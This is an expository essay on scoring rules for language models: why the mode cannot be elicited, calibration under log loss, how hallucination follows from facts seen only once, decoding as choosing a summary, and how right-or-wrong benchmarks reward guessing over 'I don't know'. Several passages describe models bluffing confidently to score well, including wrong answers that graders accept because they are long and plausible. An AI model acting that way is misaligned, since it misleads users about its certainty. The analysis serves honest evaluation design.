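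Osband's condition doesn't rule out a loss that elicits the mode, because if two densities peak at the same point, so does any mixture of them. But in 2014 Heinrich proved that no loss elicits the mode if the belief can have any density with a single highest point. The mode was the first summary known to satisfy Osband's condition without being elicitable. Heinrich's result doesn't apply to discrete beliefs, as *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) points out.

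Heinrich's proof used densities with a tall, very thin peak that contains almost none of the probability. A grader could collect any number of outcomes without one falling near such a peak. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, showed that the theorem holds even when the density must be continuous and have only one local peak. This matters because beliefs in practice may rarely look like the densities in Heinrich's proof.

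Their proof that no loss elicits the mode uses almost flat beliefs. Suppose some loss did elicit it. If a belief is spread nearly evenly between 1 and 3 days, with a slight peak at 1.5, a report of 1.5 must have a lower expected loss than a report of 2.5. If the slight peak is at 2.5 instead, a report of 2.5 must have the lower expected loss. As both peaks flatten, the expected losses under the two beliefs approach those under an even spread, so the two reports must have equal expected loss there.

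The same argument works for an even spread from 1 to 4 days. Since the reports tie over both ranges, their total losses over outcomes between 3 and 4 must be equal. Repeating this for other ranges shows that the two reports have the same loss for almost every outcome above 2.5 or below 1.5, and a further step covers the outcomes in between. Reports of 1.5 and 2.5 therefore have the same expected loss under any continuous belief, which contradicts the assumption that the loss elicits the mode.

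Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that the mode can't be computed from any finite set of identifiable numbers either, at least when beliefs can have several humps. Suppose someone proposes two numbers, and take a belief made of four separate humps of almost equal height. The two numbers put two constraints on the heights. With one hump held fixed, the other three heights can still change without changing either number, until a different hump is the tallest. The original and changed beliefs then have the same two numbers but different modes. For more numbers, the proof uses more humps. A version of it also works for mixtures of bell curves.

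This argument relies on beliefs with several peaks, so it doesn't settle whether an indirect route exists when every belief has only one local peak. If every belief is also symmetric, the mode equals the mean, so squared error elicits it.

### Counting answers that are close enough

A natural substitute counts an answer as right if it is within some distance c of the truth. Gneiting shows that the best report is then the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that contains the most probability. For the repair, if c is 1 day, the best report is 2 days, because the interval from 1 to 3 days contains 0.80 of the probability. If c is half a day, the best report is 1.5 days, because the interval from 1 to 2 days contains 0.55, even though the model considers a duration of 1.5 days impossible.

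The mode is the limit of these midpoints as c shrinks to zero. The density of a standard exponential distribution is highest at zero and falls from there, so the best interval runs from 0 to 2c. The best report is therefore c, which differs from the mode by the tolerance the grader chose.

Making c very small creates a practical problem, as a simulation that Dearborn and Frongillo adapted from Heinrich shows. In each trial, they drew 10,000 points from a density with a narrow peak near −2 and a broad, slightly lower one near 2, then found the interval that contained the most points. When c is 0.5, the most probable interval is around the broad peak. It contains about 20 per cent of the probability, compared with 18 per cent for an interval of the same size around the narrow peak. When c is between 0.1 and 0.001, the most probable interval is around the narrow peak, but the midpoint of the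 best interval in the sample was closer to that peak in only 424 to 447 of 1,000 trials. At the smallest c, an interval around either peak contains about four points on average, so luck largely determines which peak has the interval with the most points.

Language models write answers with a limited number of digits, so right-or-wrong loss does have a best report for them. Rounding plays much the same role as c. Suppose the 0.35 probability of a one-day repair is spread evenly over 24 hours, while the 0.20 probability of a two-day repair all falls in the hour when the workshop's van makes deliveries. The best answer is one day if answers are graded to the nearest day, but the delivery hour on the second day if they are graded to the nearest hour.

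### Beliefs about chances

So far the model has been unsure only about an outcome. It can also be unsure about the probability of that outcome. A loss can draw out only as much about this second kind of uncertainty as the grader's observations allow, however many numbers the model reports.

Suppose one model is certain that a coin is fair. Another is certain that it isn't, and gives equal probability to a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails. Their beliefs are very different. After seeing one toss, the second model would know every later result, while the first would have learned nothing. But both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, so the expected loss of any report r is the same for both:

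$$\tfrac12 L(r,\text{heads})+\tfrac12 L(r,\text{tails})$$

Any report that is optimal for one model is also optimal for the other, even if the report fully describes what the model thinks about the coin. So no score on that one toss can give both models a strict incentive to describe their beliefs correctly.

Azrieli and colleagues prove the general result, and their example of a drug company has the same structure. A belief about an unknown quantity, such as the coin's chance of heads, implies probabilities for the data the grader will see. The grader can elicit only those probabilities and anything that can be computed from them.

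A second toss separates the two models. The one that is certain the coin is fair gives two heads a probability of 0.25, and the other gives it 0.5. The probability a model gives to two heads is the mean of the squared chance of heads under its belief. Subtracting the square of the mean chance gives the variance of that belief, which is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Azrieli and colleagues show that two independent observations are enough to learn whether a forecaster is certain of the unknown quantity, as long as different values of it would produce different data in the long run. With n observations, the grader can elicit an approximation to a smooth belief, with a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

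A forecast of a single observation can sometimes reveal the forecaster's whole belief. Suppose an army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a forecaster who is unsure how many there are is graded on predicting the number on one tank picked at random. If there are N tanks, each number up to N has a probability of 1/N. The forecaster gives tank 50 a higher probability than tank 51 only because there might be exactly 50 tanks, so the difference between the two is the probability of exactly 50 tanks, divided by 50. Repeating this for each number recovers the whole belief about N. A forecast of a single coin toss doesn't reveal the whole belief about the coin's chance of heads, because many different beliefs give the same forecast.

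Machine-learning researchers have run into the same problem as in the coin example when trying to train models to report uncertainty about their own probabilities. They call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more knowledge could reduce it, unlike the aleatoric uncertainty of a fair coin toss. One approach trains the model to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, using a loss on ordinary outcomes. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for such reports. The coin example shows that there is none, because a strictly proper loss would need a different unique best report for each of two beliefs that give every report the same expected loss.

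The losses that researchers have proposed have best reports, but these don't follow the model's actual uncertainty. Many of the losses average an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. Suppose the ordinary loss is the squared error of the probability of heads, and the model thinks a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. If it reports this truthfully, its expected loss is 0.5, but if it claims to be certain that the coin is fair, its expected loss is only 0.25. To discourage such false certainty, researchers often add a penalty for reports that are far from an even spread over all possible probabilities. The size of the penalty then determines how much uncertainty it is best for the model to report. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), found that learners trained this way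 have an incentive to claim more or less confidence than they should, and that the uncertainty doesn't fall as the data grows.

Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the model's report is about probabilities, but the loss can compare it only with outcomes. Scoring the report properly would require a sample of true probabilities for the same case, which they argue can't exist because each case has only one true probability. They conclude that learning about this kind of uncertainty has to start from a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and that this prior affects how much uncertainty the model reports.

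Repeated outcomes are a partial alternative where available. If the workshop repaired two identical machines with the same fault, and the two repairs were independent given the fault, a loss on both outcomes could distinguish some beliefs that a loss on one outcome can't. Standard training data pairs each question with a single outcome, as in the case of the grader with one coin toss.

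## Next-word prediction learns a distribution, and decoding picks the summary

Pretraining also gives a language model only one outcome per case, the piece of text that came next. But the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, so a loss can train it to report a whole distribution. People who use the model usually see only the words chosen from that distribution by a separate step called decoding.

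### How the log loss works

The usual pretraining loss is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. If the model gave probability q(y) to the token y that came next, its loss is −log q(y). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for 0. The probabilities of other tokens affect the loss only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

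Each piece, called a token, is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each given the text before it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole text. Training on one token at a time therefore scores the model's distribution over entire texts.

Suppose that the repair times in a large collection of texts have the same frequencies p as the belief in the repair example, and that a model reports probabilities q. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

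$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y)] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{1}{p(y)} + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part is the entropy of p, which is 1.36 here, and no report can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from reporting q when p is true. To see that it can't be negative, note that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) gives

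$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) = \sum_y q(y) - \sum_y p(y) \le 0$$

where the sums run over the outcomes that can occur. The left side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only if q equals p everywhere. The log loss is therefore strictly proper.

A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to one day and 0.1 to each of the other durations has an expected loss of 1.62, which is 0.26 above the minimum. A model that gives 0.25 to each of the four durations has an expected loss only 0.03 above the minimum. A model that gives zero probability to ten days has an infinite expected loss, because a fifth of the repairs take that long.

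### Predicting what people write

The log loss elicits a whole distribution over what text comes next, which can differ from a distribution over what is true.

Suppose a manufacturer's manual misprints a repair time as 1 day when the job takes 3. Of every 100 web pages that give the time, 70 copy the misprint and 30 are correct. After the words "this repair takes", a model minimizes its expected loss on these pages by giving "1 day" a probability of 0.7 and "3 days" a probability of 0.3. This is true even if the model has read enough workshop records to work out the right answer. If it gave "3 days" a probability of 0.95, its expected loss would be 2.11 instead of 0.61.

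The surrounding text can change the prediction. If mechanics usually know about the misprint, a page by a mechanic is more likely to continue with "3 days". Representing which claim is true and who tends to make it can help a model predict text, so a model can have low log loss and represent the truth while still giving most of the probability to the error.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their paper on why models hallucinate, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe next-word prediction as optimising "plausibility, not correctness". They accept that falsehoods in the training data can cause false answers, but prove that a model can also learn to give false answers from error-free text. The proof depends on how well the model's probabilities are calibrated.

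### When training makes probabilities calibrated

A model with the lowest possible log loss would give every continuation its true frequency, so its probabilities would be calibrated, but real models don't reach that minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a proper loss, such as log loss, doesn't alone guarantee calibration for a model that can represent only some distributions.

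Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The "no" cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and an equal number of "yes" cases are spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, exactly half the cases are "yes", but the fitted curve rises there, giving a probability of about 0.33 at −0.5. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that line has a higher log loss.

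A model is calibrated if no relabelling of its finished probabilities would lower its expected loss. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time when it says 70 per cent. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 would reduce its expected loss, because the loss is strictly proper. Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for relabellings that change the probabilities smoothly. Logistic regression can't make such changes, but a large neural network could with a few extra layers, so they think it plausible that ordinary training already finds the ones that lower the loss.

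This argument is about the loss on new data, so it is consistent with the poor calibration of some image classifiers that developers trained to fit small datasets almost perfectly. Language models train on so much text that their training loss is close to their loss on new text.

Calibration on the next token is easier to explain than calibration on an answer, which can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, models that had only been pretrained, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

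The explanation is again that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. A model that is too confident in Paris could do so by reducing the probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other wording of that answer. But this works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected calibration to fail when a model reasons at length before answering, and it did on mathematics problems. Without further training, models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right on the easier problems, but it made up too small a share of the responses.

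Later training can also worsen calibration. In one family of models, the pretrained version and a version trained further with log loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on preferences between pairs of answers, was much worse. The theory doesn't predict that this version will be calibrated, because the preference loss isn't proper. These tests used trivia and school mathematics, where what people write is mostly true, so they can't show how well calibrated models are about errors that many writers share.

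### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues show that calibrated pretraining leads to false statements about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears there only once. By Alan Turing's estimate, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthday isn't in the training set. A calibrated model therefore has to give statements about such people about 20 per cent of the probability it gives to birthday statements. It can't tell which of 365 dates is correct for each person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

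A more general theorem in the same paper compares writing true statements with recognising them. It turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The test set is half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half false ones chosen at random. The theorem then gives

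$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The factor of two comes from the test set. Each false statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) there, but the model gives a probability of more than 1/|E| to any false statement that the classifier accepts. The classifier can also reject true statements. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total below the threshold, and false statements account for the rest.

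False answers are still not inevitable. The theorem counts "I don't know" as valid, so a model that always gave this reply would make no errors, although it would predict text very poorly. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues stress that models can abstain when uncertain. The model's probabilities may also be reasonable. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has represented its ignorance exactly, and the falsehood appears only when it states one of those dates as fact.

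Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the connection with very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, which is one reason the rate of false statements could stay well below the share of once-seen facts. In other experiments, some with language models, they deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40 per cent.

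An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for science, where known results make some new claims more plausible than others. If each new claim a model generates has a 20 per cent chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every four errors. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. The probability a model gives to unseen statements can therefore be useful when someone checks the results.

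### From probabilities to words

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. This approximates the mode of the distribution over texts but can miss it, because a likely first word may lead only to unlikely continuations. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability.

Suppose for now that each of the four repair times has only one wording. Greedy decoding then answers "1 day", which is right with probability 0.35. A sampled answer is right only if the random draw matches the outcome, which has probability 0.35² + 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.265. With many samples, the user can also calculate a median or a mean:

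| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, 1 day | 0.35 | 17.4 | 2.5 |
| One random sample | 0.265 | 22.3 | 3.19 |
| Median of many samples, 2 days | 0.20 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| Mean of many samples, 3.5 days | 0 | 11.15 | 2.6 |

A single sample can't beat the optimal report on any loss, because its expected loss is an average over all the answers it might give. But repeated samples reveal the distribution. Many systems also set a temperature, which changes how random the sampling is and can make the sample frequencies differ from the model's probabilities. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "1 day" would come up 46 per cent of the time instead of 35.

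The same answer can be worded in many ways, so the most probable text may not express the most probable meaning. Suppose the model divides its 0.35 for a one-day repair among "1 day" (0.14), "one day" (0.12) and "a day" (0.09), but writes three days only as "3 days" (0.25). The most probable text is now "3 days", although one day is still the most probable meaning. Finding the most probable meaning requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express each meaning.

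The problem is worse for longer texts. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) studied systems that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. Earlier researchers had found that the mode, the single most probable translation, was often an empty string, and some had blamed the training. But when Eikema and Aziz drew random samples, the lengths and word patterns were fairly close to those of human translations. Translations from beam search, which looks for high-probability texts, were further off and usually too short. The mode was a poor summary of an otherwise reasonable distribution. Probability was spread so widely that the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered, on average, only 16.4 to 57.8 per cent of it, depending on the language pair.

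### Choosing the answer that suits the metric

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss under the model's own distribution. With K sampled answers y₁ to y_K, it picks

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L(r,y_i)$$

This is the optimal report, estimated from samples instead of the exact probabilities. For translations, the loss might measure how different two sentences are. The usual method compares every sample with all the others and keeps the one with the smallest average difference, so it can only return a text the model generated.

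*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) removes this restriction by converting each response into a simpler form, such as a set of answers. Suppose a model is asked three times which oceans border the United States, and it responds "Pacific and Atlantic", "Atlantic and Arctic" and "Pacific and Arctic". If the loss counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted oceans, the best answer includes every ocean with a probability of at least one half. Each ocean appears in two of the three responses, so the best answer lists all three, although no response did. Tomov and colleagues found that answers built this way consistently beat those from standard decoding on question answering, summarisation and translation.

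For numbers, the best answer is often a simple statistic. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, use the example of a model that predicts the star rating of a product review and gives probabilities of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. The most probable rating is five stars, with an expected absolute error of 1.8. The median, three stars, has an expected error of 1.4. Their method, regression-aware inference, draws samples and applies the rule that suits the metric:

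| Metric | Best report | For the review |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | most probable answer | 5 |
| Absolute error | median | 3 |
| Squared error | mean | 3.2 |
| Ranking reviews, where a wrong order costs the difference in stars | mean | 3.2 |
| Ranking yes-or-no cases | probability of "yes" | 0.4, if the question is whether the review gives five stars |

The original tests used PaLM-2, a Google model family from 2023, with 16 samples per question. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, the mean reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On Amazon reviews, the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the same two models. The gains were smaller for larger models. Their predictions were sometimes more concentrated on one answer, which leaves less difference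 between the summaries.

In *OmniPred*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model with log loss to write the results of technical experiments as text, then drew several predictions for each case. They chose to report the median because it gave lower errors than the mean in their tests, a difference they attributed to outliers. They also measured error with a form of absolute error, which favours the median.

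All of these methods use the model's distribution as it stands. If the model puts 70 per cent of the probability on a misprinted repair time, the median and the mode will both equal the misprinted time.

### Training for one summary

The log loss ignores the distance between numbers. If the correct score is 1, a model that puts probability 0.9 on 5 gets the same loss as one that puts 0.9 on 2, provided both give 1 the same probability. This doesn't change the optimal report, which is still the true distribution, but it can matter for a model that doesn't reach it.

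Regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, which Lukasik and others introduced in 2025, trains the model on the squared error of its mean:

$$\Big(y^* - \sum_y y\,q(y)\Big)^2$$

where y* is the correct number. The loss depends on the probabilities only through their mean, so it no longer elicits the whole distribution. For the repair, a model could give 0.72 to one day and 0.28 to ten days and have the same expected loss as one that reported all four true probabilities, because both have a mean of about 3.5 days. After such training, the model's probabilities may no longer be a sound guide to how likely each answer is.

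*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) combines this loss with written reasoning to train models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. They first train a model on reasoning written by GPT-4, then train a fresh copy of the original model on reasoning that the first one writes. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets was 0.650, compared with 0.557 for log-loss training with reasoning and 0.623 for RAFT, which uses no reasoning. Their formula also applies the log loss to the score itself, so the true distribution of scores remains the unique best report for any given piece of reasoning.

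*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small additional network to output a number from the model's internal states, so the language model doesn't write the number as text. The paper compares the methods on six datasets with four language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The error in the table is the root mean squared error as a percentage of the range of scores.

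| Method | Average correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer, no further training | 0.550 | 25.1 |
| Regression-aware inference, no further training | 0.560 | 25.5 |
| Written answer after log-loss training | 0.572 | 18.9 |
| Regression-aware inference after log-loss training | 0.618 | 17.9 |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7 |
| RELISH | 0.729 | 12.6 |

Without further training, regression-aware inference barely improved the correlation and slightly increased the error. The models' probabilities probably matched the human ratings poorly, because otherwise the mean would have had the lowest expected squared error. After log-loss training on rated examples, regression-aware inference improved both measures.

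RELISH did best overall, though RAFT was better with fewer than 256 training examples. RELISH uses Huber loss and RAFT uses squared error, but Su and Lease found that most of RELISH's advantage came from the design of the network. The language model is unchanged, so it still writes the same answers, and the number it writes can differ from the one the added network gives.

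## Right-or-wrong grading rewards the best guess

After pretraining, most of the grades that shape a language model apply to finished answers, and the most common grade is right or wrong. Benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Some graders accept only an exact match with a reference answer, while others use a program or another language model to decide whether the model's answer is equivalent to the reference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models on mathematics and programming, uses the same rule to give a reward of 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

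### The best guess, whatever its probability

All of these rules amount to right-or-wrong loss with the sign reversed, so the best report is again the mode. For the repair, the mode is "1 day", which has a probability of only 0.35. A model certain of a one-day repair would give the same answer, so the grader couldn't tell the two models apart by their answers. The best guess can be far less likely than 0.35. A model with no idea of someone's birthday still does best by naming a date, although any date has a probability of only about 1 in 365.

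Right-or-wrong grading normally gives "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never optimal, whatever the model believes. They assume a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which the grader accepts. The probabilities that each answer is right must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a positive probability of being right. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than the zero for abstaining. The proof also applies to a model that can search the web, whenever the search leaves it unsure.

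Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the same point about training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A 0/1 reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer the model was certain of, and it gives an abstention the same score as an error. They connect this to the overconfidence that researchers have measured in models trained this way.

If a model writes each answer y with probability π(y), its expected reward is the sum of π(y)p(y). This weighted average of the probabilities of being right is largest when all the weight is on the mode, so training with this reward pushes the model to write "1 day" every time instead of varying its answers in proportion to its beliefs.

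### Near misses, extra attempts and votes

Small changes to the rule change the best answer:

| Grading rule | Best report for the repair | Probability of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer, one attempt | 1 day | 0.35 |
| Within one day, one attempt | 2 days | 0.80 |
| Exact answer, two attempts | 1 day and 3 days | 0.60 |
| Within one day, two attempts | 2 days and 10 days | 1.00 |

Accepting answers within one day of the truth favours "2 days", as in the earlier example. With two attempts that must match exactly, the best list contains the two most probable answers. If the grader allows both a second attempt and a tolerance, the best list leaves out the most probable answer.

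Programming tests often use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. A model that could plan its attempts together would submit its k most probable answers. Usually, though, the attempts are independent samples, so the model can't avoid repeating itself. Its chance of success is then

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\Big(1-\big(1-\pi(y)\big)^k\Big)$$

With k = 1, pass@k is highest when the model always gives the mode. With k = 2, the best policy for the repair is to write "1 day" 49 per cent of the time, "3 days" 29 per cent, and "2 days" and "10 days" 11 per cent each. The probability that at least one of the two answers is right is then 0.47, compared with 0.35 for a model that writes "1 day" twice. So pass@k rewards some variety when k is above 1, though the best proportions still differ from the model's beliefs.

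The number of runs doesn't determine which measure a tester is using. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, runs some tests three or five times per question but still reports pass@1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It averages the runs instead of giving credit for the best one, so the optimal answer in each run is still the mode.

In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and the user or developer submits the most frequent answer. As the number of samples grows, that answer becomes more likely to be the mode of the model's distribution. For the repair, voting raises the chance of being right from 0.265 with one sample towards a limit of 0.35.

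Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In the earlier example of the misprinted manual, the model gives the misprinted time a probability of 0.7 and the correct time 0.3. One sample is right 30 per cent of the time, a vote among five samples is right 16 per cent of the time, and a vote among thousands is almost never right. The winning answer's share of the votes would show how divided the samples were, but a right-or-wrong grader gives no credit for reporting it.

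### When "I don't know" becomes the better reply

A grader can make abstention worthwhile by charging for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the best guess has probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. For the repair, the exact answer "1 day" has a probability of 0.35, and "2 days" with a one-day tolerance has 0.80:

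| Penalty L | Threshold | Expected score of "1 day", exact | Expected score of "2 days", within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −5.50 | −1.00 |

The model should abstain when the score is negative. At a penalty of 3, it should answer "I don't know" if only the exact day counts, and "2 days" if a near miss also counts.

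A grader can give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors, with scores of 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The threshold is then t. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty rule with L = t/(1 − t), so the two rules create the same incentive. A penalty of 3 corresponds to 75 per cent credit for abstaining.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, and Kalai and colleagues trace this idea to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on automatic recognition studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Kalai and colleagues note that several Indian entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT have used it. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices. This put the threshold at 0.20, the chance that a blind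 guess is right, so a student who could rule out even one choice gained on average by guessing.

A penalty therefore reveals slightly more than the mode. Whether the model answers or abstains shows whether the probability it gives its best guess is above or below the threshold. Repeating the question with other thresholds narrows the range. A model that answers at a threshold of 0.3 and abstains at 0.4 gives its best guess a probability between the two, if it follows the rule.

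Training can also give credit for abstaining. *Binary RAR*, the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), gives 1 for a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. That sets the threshold for answering at 1, so a model that maximised this reward would answer only when it was certain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved only part of the way there. After training, it abstained on 55.2 per cent of the factual questions in the PopQA dataset, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. It still got most of those wrong, when abstaining would have earned it more reward. The reward determines which way training pushes the model, but evidently not how far the model moves.

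### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues took ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 and checked whether a model could get any credit for admitting that it didn't know.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | none |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning, multiple choice | none |
| IFEval | following instructions | none |
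| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | none |
| WildBench | replies to real users' requests | partial |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | none |
| MATH, level 5 | competition mathematics | none |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | none |
| SWE-bench | fixing faults in software | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | none |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favour guessing. A language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to fair replies even if they contain factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could easily get the lower grade. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers that are long and plausible, which further rewards bluffing.

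Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a second measure, calibration error, which compares the confidence that models state with how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this can't replace a measure of false answers, because a model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would have perfect calibration.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei and colleagues designed the test with three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) and wrote in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) that an ideal model wouldn't attempt questions when it wasn't confident of the answer. Developers still often quote only the accuracy.

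| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was guessing and GPT-5-mini mostly wasn't, so o4-mini had higher accuracy but nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini.

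### Putting the rule in the question

If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model has to work out how much certainty the grader requires. The right amount depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions, as the instructions of many exams do. They also want developers to add such rules to the benchmarks that already get attention, because a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if every other test rewarded guessing.

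They tried this on SimpleQA with four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked whether scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. In this method, the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

Each cell in the table gives two average scores per question, the first without the check and the second with it.

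| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

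Subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 from the score without a penalty gives the share of wrong answers. Without a stated rule, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent of questions, and GPT-5's from about 44 to 14 per cent. It also removed some right answers, which lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

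With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including plain accuracy. The accuracy gain came from a different method, though. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead. That gain is unsurprising, since choosing between two attempts should beat making one. The comparison still shows why stating the rule is useful, because a system given the rule can switch between these methods.

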